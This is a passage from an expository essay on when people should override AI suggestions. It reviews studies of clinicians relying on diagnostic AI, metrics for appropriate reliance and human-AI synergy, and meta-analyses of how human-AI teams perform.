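Sometimes a person should override even a very good system. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an acquaintance knows that he has just broken his leg. The acquaintance should predict that he will stay at home, because the formula lacks this decisive fact.

Most facts that seem to justify an override are much weaker evidence than a broken leg. The formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go. To reverse the prediction, a new fact must be more than nine times as likely on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily passes that test. If the acquaintance has only noticed that he looks tired, and he looks tired twice as often before evenings at home as before evenings out, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, which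 is still an 82% chance that he will go.

People override AI suggestions too often partly because every case has some unusual detail that can seem to justify it. They often can't tell whether the AI has already taken that detail into account, and they rarely learn what would have happened if they had followed its suggestion. The harm from unnecessary overrides can easily outweigh the benefit of good ones. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person correctly overrides two of its ten errors. If she also overrides it in ten other cases for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, she will spoil about nine right answers and correct about one wrong one. She will end up with about 84 right answers, six fewer than the AI alone.

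According to Dietvorst and colleagues, Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies found that formulas outperformed human judges, and a later analysis of 136 studies found that their average advantage was 10%. These results are averages over whole sets of cases, so overriding a formula could still be right in a few of them.

### Physicians monitoring themselves and the AI

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues recorded how physicians decide whether to override AI advice. In the main experiment, 47 medical students and doctors with up to a year's experience thought aloud while judging from CT scans whether patients had the lung disease COPD. Each diagnosed one patient without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The researchers had written the advice themselves but told participants it was 90% accurate.

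Participants' diagnoses were correct 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the people who received wrong advice, 36 had a correct first impression, and the published figures imply that at least 12 of them gave it up.

Jussupow and colleagues argue that physicians have to monitor both their own reasoning and the system's, and that many errors come from neglecting one or the other. Some participants settled disagreements with the AI by comparing how much they trusted themselves and the AI in general, without looking at the scan again. Others reviewed only their own reasoning, or looked only for reasons the AI might be right or wrong. The most thorough participants checked both answers against the data. When the AI disagreed with one of them, she went through the scan again from top to bottom, considered what might support the AI's answer, and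 kept her correct diagnosis.

A few participants invented a problem with the case to explain why the AI was wrong. One blamed its answer on a single measurement of lung density, although all the measurements pointed to the correct diagnosis, and another blamed a badly rendered image, although the image had no fault. They were right to reject the advice, but people who can always find such a reason could reject good advice just as easily. Participants who explained the advice away this way were the most satisfied with their decisions and among the most confident.

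Another participant tried to compromise when he saw signs of COPD but the AI advised that the patient didn't have it. He diagnosed only emphysema, which can be a symptom of COPD. Compromising on a diagnosis can leave a patient without the right treatment, even though compromising with an adviser often reduces the error in a numerical estimate.

Twelve radiologists with an average of nine years' experience also took part. They ignored contradictory advice more often than the novices did, even when it was correct, and made more compromises of this kind. Their accuracy with advice was not detectably different from the novices', but a group of 12 is too small to rule out a large difference.

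### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Physicians often have information the AI lacks. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be pus from pneumonia or blood from a cancer, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. An AI given only the image has no information about the cough.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how patients' clinical histories and an AI's predictions affect radiologists' accuracy. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients, with or without each kind of information, and judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The AI, an academic system from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

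The clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments about 4% closer to the panel's, so their extra knowledge was real but modest in value. The AI's predictions produced no significant improvement on average, although radiologists did move towards them. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

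Here the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1). In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave their own reading more than three times the weight they gave the AI.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 9. The new odds should be 9 to 4, or a 69% chance, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say 34%. If she follows up only when disease is more likely than not, she won't follow up, so she has in effect overridden the AI even though its prediction raised her estimate.

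If radiologists had only underweighted the AI's predictions, the AI would have been less useful but not harmful, because their estimates would still have moved in the right direction. The harm arose because they treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though these were based on the same X-rays they had read themselves. A radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow may take an AI score of 30% as a further sign of disease, because it is higher than the usual rate. But if the score already takes that shadow into account, it may be a reason for her to be less worried. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their estimates, although on average they should have lowered them.

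The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a disease was absent but harmed their performance when it was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Telling radiologists to give the AI more weight would be a poor remedy on its own, because they would then overreact more to its uncertain predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions properly with their own judgement.

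The researchers randomly offered some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, but it had no significant effect. They also tested whether radiologists let the AI raise their estimate of disease but never lower it, as fear of liability might lead them to do. But radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. Nobody could sue them over these old cases, however, so liability may have more influence in a clinic.

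### Trust among dermatologists

Greater trust might help if physicians give AI too little weight. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 223 dermatologists with an average of about 15 years' experience. For each of 24 skin lesions, they placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw an AI's rating and could then move the slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24.

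The dermatologists' average weight of advice was only about 0.1. Their accuracy rose from roughly 64% to 65%, although they would have scored 79% by copying the AI. They switched to the right answer only 10% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and they kept the right answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong.

Counting switches misses some smaller changes of mind. A dermatologist who moves from 70% malignant to 65% after the AI says 20% has a weight of advice of 0.1, but her answer is still "malignant", so it doesn't count as a switch. The scoring also treated any rating close to the middle as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers came from people who were undecided.

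Dermatologists who trusted the AI more adopted more of its correct advice, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers when it was wrong. For each extra point on a five-point trust scale, they adopted correct advice about 5 percentage points more often and kept their correct answers about 7 points less often. Both links were weak. The study's test statistics imply that trust explained about 6% of the variation in adopting correct advice and 4% of the variation in keeping correct answers.

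Although the second change was larger, extra trust might still have helped overall, because the AI was usually right when it and the dermatologist disagreed. Only the AI was right at first in 1,384 cases, and only the dermatologist was in 569. If trust caused these differences, one more point of trust would have added about 69 right answers and lost about 40. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in trust could have lowered accuracy overall. More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI less, but they gained about as much accuracy from it as the others.

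### Learning whether an override was right

The researchers in these experiments had a standard for judging each override. In ordinary practice, overriding the AI can prevent anyone from finding out whether the override was right. A woman whose radiologist rejects an AI's alert usually has no further tests, so researchers in the German screening study could not yet tell how often such rejections were right. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and Agarwal and colleagues used an expert panel partly to avoid it.

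Overrides in the other direction can be checked much sooner. When the German radiologists suspected cancer in a scan that the AI had tagged as normal, a recall could lead to tests within weeks. The programme could therefore count the cancers these overrides found long before it could count those missed by rejecting alerts. Counting only early results would make the radiologists' overrides look better than they were.

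The override rate doesn't measure how often people reject good suggestions. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans, for example, doesn't show how many of the rejected plans would have worked. A screening programme could learn more by sending a random sample of rejected alerts to another radiologist, who would read the scans without knowing the first decision. Even a small sample would give an early estimate of how many good alerts were being rejected.

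## How joint human-AI performance is measured

To find out whether people make better decisions with an AI, researchers compare the accuracy of the final decisions with one of two baselines. Augmentation means that a person does better with the AI than alone. Synergy, also called complementarity, means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The share of suggestions that people override doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

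gain over the person = joint accuracy − person's accuracy alone

gain over the better of the two = joint accuracy − higher of the person's and the AI's accuracy alone

The same data can show augmentation without synergy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven data sets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final diagnosis. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with suggestions from a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) diagnosed bowel growths from video clips with suggestions from a real AI.

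| | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knee MRI** | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| **Colorectal video** | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The radiologists gained about one percentage point from using the AI, but they would have gained four by always following it. With the AI, the endoscopists were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, so their results show synergy as well as augmentation.

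A hospital whose doctors now work alone mainly needs to know about augmentation. One that could let the AI decide by itself also needs to know about synergy, because without it, involving doctors makes diagnoses no more accurate than the AI's own, and possibly less. The hospital may still want doctors involved for other reasons, such as having someone responsible for the decision.

Some researchers use "synergy" to mean gains over the person working alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate it at 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and 24 with GPT-4o. (Their project page still gives 23 and 29, the figures from an earlier version.) Their data come from *ChatBench* (2025), in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot.

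People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, Llama got 39% and GPT-4o got 71%. Adding the estimated gains to 55.5% suggests that people reached about 72% with Llama and 80% with GPT-4o, though this is rough because the estimates adjust for question difficulty. People scored higher alone than Llama did, so all 16 points gained with Llama count as synergy in the strict sense. But only about 9 of the 24 points gained with GPT-4o count, because GPT-4o scored higher alone than people did. Choosing the AI with the most synergy would therefore mean choosing Llama, even though people got more questions right with GPT-4o.

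Comparing people's answers before and after they see an AI suggestion can also make the AI seem more helpful than it is, because people get a second look at the case and might have corrected some mistakes without the suggestion. Researchers can avoid this by having a control group reconsider its answers without AI.

### Eight patterns

Adding the person's first answer to the usual four-cell table of over-reliance and under-reliance gives eight patterns. Campagner and colleagues write each as three digits, for the first answer, the AI's suggestion and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

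| Pattern | First answer | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **000** | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| **001** | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| **010** | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| **011** | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| **100** | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| **101** | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| **110** | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
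| **111** | Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |

All three accuracies follow from these counts. In the MRI study, the radiologists' first answers were right in the last four rows, which contain 1,181 of the 1,548 cases, or 76%. (Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans each would have given only 1,440 answers, so the study's description and its counts don't quite match.)

Researchers do not agree on what to call the patterns. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three naming schemes in use. When a person starts out wrong and accepts a correct suggestion (011), two of the schemes classify this as appropriate or correct reliance, and the third as "beneficial over-reliance". When the person's first answer, the AI's suggestion and the person's final answer are all wrong (000), one scheme classifies this as over-reliance, another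 leaves it out, and the third classifies it as "detrimental reliance". Over-reliance rates from two papers may therefore measure different things.

### Two reliance ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that use only the cases in which exactly one of the two was right at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of right suggestions that people take up when their own first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI's suggestion is wrong. If n₀₁₁ is the number of cases with the pattern 011, and so on, then

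relative AI reliance = n₀₁₁ / (n₀₁₁ + n₀₁₀)

relative self-reliance = n₁₀₁ / (n₁₀₁ + n₁₀₀)

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Knee MRI** | 46/284 = 16% | 202/223 = 91% |
| **Colorectal video** | 827/1,078 = 77% | 954/1,494 = 64% |

The radiologists almost never abandoned a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, but they also rejected five out of six suggestions that would have corrected a wrong one. The endoscopists accepted most of the correct suggestions, but they also abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

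The four-cell table makes the radiologists' over-reliance look like a bigger problem than their under-reliance because it leaves out what they had decided before seeing the AI's suggestions. Their final decisions matched 103 of the AI's 306 wrong suggestions, for an over-reliance rate of 34%, and went against 249 of its 1,242 right ones, for an under-reliance rate of 20%. In 82 of the 103 cases, the radiologist had already made the same mistake before seeing the suggestion, and most of the right suggestions only confirmed what the radiologist had already said. In cases where the suggestion could have changed the outcome, the radiologists followed 9% of the wrong suggestions and refused 84% of the right ones.

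Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at first, because nobody can tell whether a person who keeps a shared answer is relying on the AI or on herself. This excludes two thirds of the MRI cases and three quarters of the colorectal ones. The ratio for relative AI reliance then covers only cases the person got wrong, which are mostly hard for her, and the ratio for relative self-reliance covers only cases she got right. Two people of different skill are therefore scored on different cases, even if they read the same scans.

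A high value on one ratio can be misleading. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. Without the highlighted words, relative self-reliance was 72%, meaning that people kept 72% of their right answers when the AI suggested a wrong one. The researchers took this as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong. But the same group accepted 28% of the wrong suggestions and only 30% of the right ones, so their high self-reliance mostly shows that they seldom changed their minds.

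People who saw the highlighted words adopted 39% of the correct suggestions and 31% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 2.5 points after they saw the advice, while the other group's fell by 1.6 points. The highlighting therefore probably helped somewhat.

Other measures combine the same counts in different ways. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer. It was 13% for the radiologists and 53% for the endoscopists, but the fraction alone doesn't show whether people were right to switch. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people accept right suggestions by the rate at which they accept wrong ones, so a value of 1 means people can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones. It also adapts the ratios to tasks with graded answers, where a suggestion can be wrong but still better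 than the person's own answer.

### What synergy requires

The eight counts are enough to work out when synergy occurs. The final decision is right in the patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. When one total is subtracted from the other, the patterns they share cancel out. Doing the same for the person's first answers gives

joint − AI = n₁₀₁ + n₀₀₁ − n₀₁₀ − n₁₁₀

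joint − person = n₀₁₁ + n₀₀₁ − n₁₀₀ − n₁₁₀

Synergy exists when both results are above zero.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal video |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint − AI** | 202 + 1 − 238 − 11 = −46 | 954 + 245 − 251 − 173 = 775 |
| **Joint − person** | 46 + 1 − 21 − 11 = 15 | 827 + 245 − 540 − 173 = 359 |

Campagner and colleagues begin with a simpler case, in which people always keep an answer that the AI shares. Then n₀₀₁ and n₁₁₀ are both zero, and synergy requires exactly two conditions:

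- **Human correction** (n₁₀₁ > n₀₁₀): when the person overrides the AI, she is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction** (n₀₁₁ > n₁₀₀): when the person switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong.

If the AI is more accurate than the person overall, human correction is enough for synergy, because algorithmic correction then follows from it. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough. The two conditions together also guarantee synergy when people sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI agree on, provided that they are right at least as often as wrong when they do.

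When people do reject answers they share with the AI, synergy can also occur without both conditions, if they correct enough of the shared mistakes. In any data that show synergy, both of the general differences above are positive by definition, because they restate what it means for the joint decisions to be more accurate. A hospital can use the counts to find out which kind of case lowers its accuracy, but not why its doctors override or switch as they do. No set of counts could contradict Campagner and colleagues' theorem about the two conditions, although they describe one of their clinical results as empirical validation of it.

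| | Alone | AI | Together | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knee MRI** | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 16% | 91% |
| **Heart rhythm (ECG)** | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 41% | 86% |
| **Bleeding risk, endoscopy** | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 37% | 85% |
| **Small-bowel inflammation** | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 34% | 85% |
| **Ulcerative colitis** | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 34% | 78% |
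| **Colorectal video** | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 77% | 64% |
| **Spinal X-rays** | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 81% | 90% |

Clinicians did better with the AI than alone in all seven data sets, but only the last three show synergy. Two of the results were close. In the small-bowel study, the joint decisions had 21 fewer correct answers than the AI out of 4,480, and in the colitis study they had 70 more than the clinicians out of 4,336. Both studies used only 30 cases, so a different 30 might have reversed the result. The largest gain, in the X-ray study, comes from only 12 images. Seven data sets are also too few to show how common synergy is, which would require pooling results from many more experiments.

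### Whether a strong AI stops people from correcting it

In all four data sets without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians failed to correct its mistakes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that when an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, they rely on it too much and stop catching its mistakes.

The MRI counts don't fit this explanation. The radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. If they had kept it in all 223, they would still have had 25 fewer correct answers than the AI. Most of their shortfall came from the 238 correct suggestions they rejected. To outperform the AI, they needed to accept only 47 more of these, which would have raised their relative AI reliance from 16% to 33%.

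The "human correction" condition compares good overrides with bad ones, so it can fail because people rarely correct the AI or because they override it too often, though the name suggests only the first. In the 507 cases where either the radiologist or the AI was right, but not both, the radiologists overrode the AI 440 times, and the AI was right in 238 of those.

In the other three data sets without synergy, clinicians also rejected about 6 to 9 suggestions that would have corrected a wrong answer for every wrong suggestion that led them to abandon a right one. Across the seven data sets, clinicians showed no sign of giving in more to stronger AIs. They kept 85% to 91% of their right answers where the AI was better than they were, and 64% to 90% where it was not. However, these comparisons involve different doctors and tasks. A proper test would give similar doctors the same cases and vary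 only the AI's accuracy.

A stronger AI makes synergy harder to achieve even if people's behaviour doesn't change. The human-AI team has to beat a higher score, and people have fewer AI mistakes to catch. The AI is also right in more of the disagreements, so the same habit of overriding it leads people to reject more correct suggestions.

Campagner and colleagues also suggest that synergy depends on people and the AI making different mistakes. Some difference is necessary, since partners who always make the same mistakes can't correct each other, but the degree of overlap doesn't explain these results. In the MRI study, which found no synergy, the person and the AI were both wrong in 5.4% of cases, close to the 4.7% expected if their errors were independent. In the colorectal study, which did find synergy, both were wrong in 13% of cases, twice the expected 6.3%. The endoscopists had fewer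 chances to benefit from the AI's different mistakes but made better use of them.

### Appropriate reliance without synergy

Better scores on both reliance ratios do not guarantee synergy. Only the colitis study showed synergy, even though clinicians in the bleeding study accepted slightly more of the correct suggestions (37% against 34%) and kept more of their own correct answers (85% against 78%).

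The two studies differ in who was right more often when the clinicians and the AI disagreed. In the bleeding study, only the AI was right in 1,025 cases and only the clinician in 485. In the colitis study, the figures were 519 and 635. Rejecting most of the AI's correct suggestions hurt joint performance far more in the bleeding study because there were about twice as many of them.

How much this matters can be worked out from the conditions for synergy. Let A be relative AI reliance, S relative self-reliance, and q the number of cases in which only the AI is right divided by the number in which only the person is. If people keep every answer that the AI shares, synergy requires

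(1 − S) / A < q < S / (1 − A)

With the clinicians' ratios from the colitis study, synergy requires q to be between 0.66 and 1.17, and it was 0.82. With the ratios from the bleeding study, q has to be between 0.42 and 1.34, but it was 2.11. The reliance of the clinicians in the bleeding study would have produced synergy with a wider range of AIs, but this AI outperformed them by too much.

When people only choose between their own answer and the AI's, synergy requires A + S to be greater than 1, whatever the value of q. In other words, people must adopt right suggestions more often than wrong ones. The hotel-review group without highlighted words barely met this minimum, at 1.01.

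Researchers can also change q by choosing which cases to include. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that half of its suggestions were wrong. If a group with the same two ratios judged ordinary reviews, was right 55.5% of the time alone, and made errors independently of the AI, it would reach about 65% accuracy with the AI. The group would gain 9 points over working alone, instead of the small loss in the experiment, but would still be 21 points less accurate than the AI.

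The term "appropriate reliance" causes part of the confusion because researchers define it differently. Schemmer and colleagues say that people show it only if they achieve synergy. Campagner and colleagues require both ratios to exceed 50%, which the colitis clinicians did not achieve. Meeting that standard doesn't guarantee synergy. Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and only the AI is right in 75 of them and only the person in the other 25. If both ratios are 60%, the person will be right in 45 + 15 = 60 cases, but would have been right in 75 by always following the AI.

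Other studies use the term for the share of all suggestions that people handle correctly, by following right ones and rejecting wrong ones. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise this share, even if their judgement doesn't improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not detectably depend on whether the AI was right.

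### Splitting the loss

The ratios treat every disagreement between a person and the AI as equally easy to resolve. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Their baseline is the score a person would get by always following either their own answers or the AI's, whichever score better overall. The difference between this baseline and the ideal score is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the answers case by case, and the researchers express people's losses as shares of that difference.

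Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 60, only the AI on 15, only the person on 10 and neither on 15. Suppose also that each question contains enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to tell who is right.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| **Baseline: always follow the AI** | 75 |
| **Person's actual choices** | 78 |
| **Ideal choices at the person's rate of following the AI** | 84 |
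| **Ideal choices** | 85 |

The person follows the AI in 16 of the 25 disagreements where one of them is right, but the AI is right in only 12 of those 16. The ideal decision-maker follows it in only the 15 cases where it is right. The person loses one right answer, or 10% of the possible gain, by following the AI once too often, which is her reliance loss. She loses another six, or 60%, by following it in the wrong cases, which is her discrimination loss. She achieves the remaining 30%.

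Guo and colleagues used this method to re-analyse three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with help from an AI that was much more accurate than they were. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown synergy whatever its participants did, although a comparison of accuracies alone would have suggested that they were at fault.

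In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar ability. Together they did better than either did alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not help, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that these participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would have done little good.

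The ideal score is hard to estimate. If every case is a different piece of text, the data contain only one outcome for each, so a computer can "predict" every outcome perfectly by memorising it, which makes the ideal score too high. Grouping similar cases avoids this but discards details that a person could have used, which makes the score too low. Guo and colleagues calculated both versions and reached the same conclusions with each. The ideal decision-maker also has to choose either the person's answer or the AI's, so the method can't account for people who reach a third answer or realise that both are wrong.

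### Ability with an AI

Averages for a whole group don't show who works well with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann address this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Someone who gets three hard questions right then scores higher than someone who gets three easy ones right. They give each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. In its simplest form, the model is

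log(odds of a right answer) = ability − difficulty of the question

with a different ability for each of the two conditions.

The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with a chatbot was 0.34, so the best people alone were often not the best with a chatbot. But most people answered only three questions alone, too few to rank individuals. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. The two abilities seem distinct, but it is unclear how distinct.

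Abilities also varied less when people worked with AI. The standard deviation fell by about 35%. Riedl and Weidmann say that AI shrank the gap between people by 59%, but that figure is the fall in variance, which is measured in squared units and so is a less natural measure of the gap.

Riedl and Weidmann's model can handle conversations, which are hard to analyse with the eight patterns. A diagnostic AI gives one suggestion for each scan, but a chatbot's suggestions depend on what the user asks. *ChatBench* found that a chatbot's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people would be with it. Riedl and Weidmann therefore included the chatbot's solo accuracy on each question in their analysis. People improved even on questions that the chatbot could not solve alone, so copying its usual answer cannot explain those gains.

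Riedl and Weidmann got different results when they applied a similar model to data from 1,621 people in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, who saw an AI's suggestion but could not talk to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people did worse with it than without it. People also differed a great deal in how readily they deferred to the AI. Someone who defers readily will score well with an accurate AI and badly with an inaccurate one, so a score for "ability with AI" may apply only to AIs of similar accuracy.

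It is also unclear what the ability consists of. People whose prompts took more account of what information the chatbot had did better with it, but not detectably better when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann see this as a sign of theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows. But language models rated people's theory of mind from their prompts, and a clear prompt can get a better answer even if its writer wasn't thinking about what information the chatbot had.

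*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* tested how well 780 working adults in Türkiye judged AI recommendations in 24 workplace scenarios. One general component accounted for much of the variation in their scores, and people who scored well also tended to do well on ordinary tests of reasoning and memory. Scores correlated at 0.41 with a separate measure of decision quality and helped predict it even after the researchers accounted for the ordinary tests. But participants completed the AI test and the decision measure at about the same time, so the study can't show whether the test predicts how well people will later work with AI.

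### Time, effort and unequal errors

All the accuracy measures ignore what the decision took to make. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how effort changes the best choice for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem herself. She should accept if

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

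If a person gains 60 for a right answer, loses 40 for a wrong one and spends effort worth 10 to solve the problem herself, she should accept the AI's answer whenever the AI is at most 10 percentage points less accurate than she is. Measuring only accuracy would capture the accuracy she lost but not the effort she saved. Holstein and colleagues call accepting a less accurate AI's answer in this case over-reliance too, but attribute it to how people are rewarded, because a perfectly rational and well-informed person would do the same.

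Researchers can account for effort by measuring how long people take as well as how accurate they are. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans. Alone, she takes 10 minutes per scan and makes 20 errors. With an AI, she takes 4 minutes per scan and makes 21 errors. She is slightly less accurate with the AI, but she saves 10 hours that she could spend on other patients. Whether the time saved justifies the extra error depends on what the error does to the patient, and the hospital has to decide how much harm it would accept.

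Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so two teams with the same accuracy could do very different amounts of harm. The seven data sets give the number of wrong diagnoses, but not how many were missed diseases and how many were false alarms. Weighting errors by their harm, as Guo and colleagues do, can change which partner is better. Suppose that in 100 scans, a doctor alone misses 2 cancers and raises 18 false alarms, while an AI alone misses 8 and raises 4. The AI is more accurate, with 12 errors to the doctor's 20. But if a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor's errors add up to 38 and the AI's to 84, so the two together have to beat the doctor's score.

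## Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

On average, people do better with an AI than alone, but the two together do worse than whichever of them does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classifies or predicts. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The effect was medium to large when people with an AI were compared with people alone (g = 0.64), and small and negative when they were compared with the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

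The results varied widely, depending on the task and on who was better at it.

| | Average g against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| **Choosing among fixed options** | −0.27 |
| **Creating open-ended content, such as text or images** | +0.19 |
| **People better than the AI** | +0.46 |
| **AI better than the people** | −0.54 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, but it is significantly higher than the figure for choices.

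Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was equally accurate on different tasks.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures fit that explanation. If people only chose between their own answer and the AI's, and the two made errors independently, then people picked the right answer in about 60% of the hotel reviews where exactly one of the two was right. Always following the AI would have been right in 69% of those cases. For birds, they picked the right answer in 86% of such cases, while always keeping their own answer would have been right in 61%.

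Some of the average loss may come from the comparison itself. Researchers use the same noisy scores to decide whether the person or the AI is better and to set the score the team has to beat, and the higher score is more likely to have been raised by luck. If a person and an AI are equally accurate and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This bias is far too small to explain the losses where the AI was well ahead.

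The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. A re-analysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on outcomes. Studies with feedback showed higher synergy, though the evidence is tentative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the most recent studies in the pool, from 2022 and 2023, show no clear average loss or gain.

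### Newer experiments with generative AI

The 2024 average is weak evidence about chatbots, but the same researchers have since pooled experiments that used only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the agents will repeat the process as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers.

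| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| **Against people alone** | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| **Against the better of the two** | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, yet their results are similar. The estimated loss is larger in the new one, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 when experiments with extreme results are excluded. There is therefore no good evidence that synergy has become more or less common.

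Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so the estimate of synergy comes from a small and perhaps unusual subset. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which suggests the estimated gain of +0.53 may be too high. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI, from a different company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted averages, spreads or sample sizes.

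Experiments that gave people and the AI different parts of a task had better results against both baselines. This is promising, but the 2024 analysis contained only three such experiments, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Riedl and Weidmann are more optimistic. They found synergy in conversations with chatbots and argue that one-way advice is the problem. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where people could not question the AI, people and AI together achieved only 21–38% of the gain available from always picking the right answer when either the person or the AI had it. The combination still beat both alone, but when Riedl and Weidmann tested whether this would hold for new questions of the same kind, it held for judging the sentiment of texts and not for law-school problems. Conversation may well help, but *AutoAnalysis* covers many systems that people can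 converse with and still finds an average loss.

Pooling opinions from several people and AI systems can also give better results than either alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. A doctor who sees one AI suggestion has to weigh it against her own opinion herself.

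### What a perfect chooser could gain

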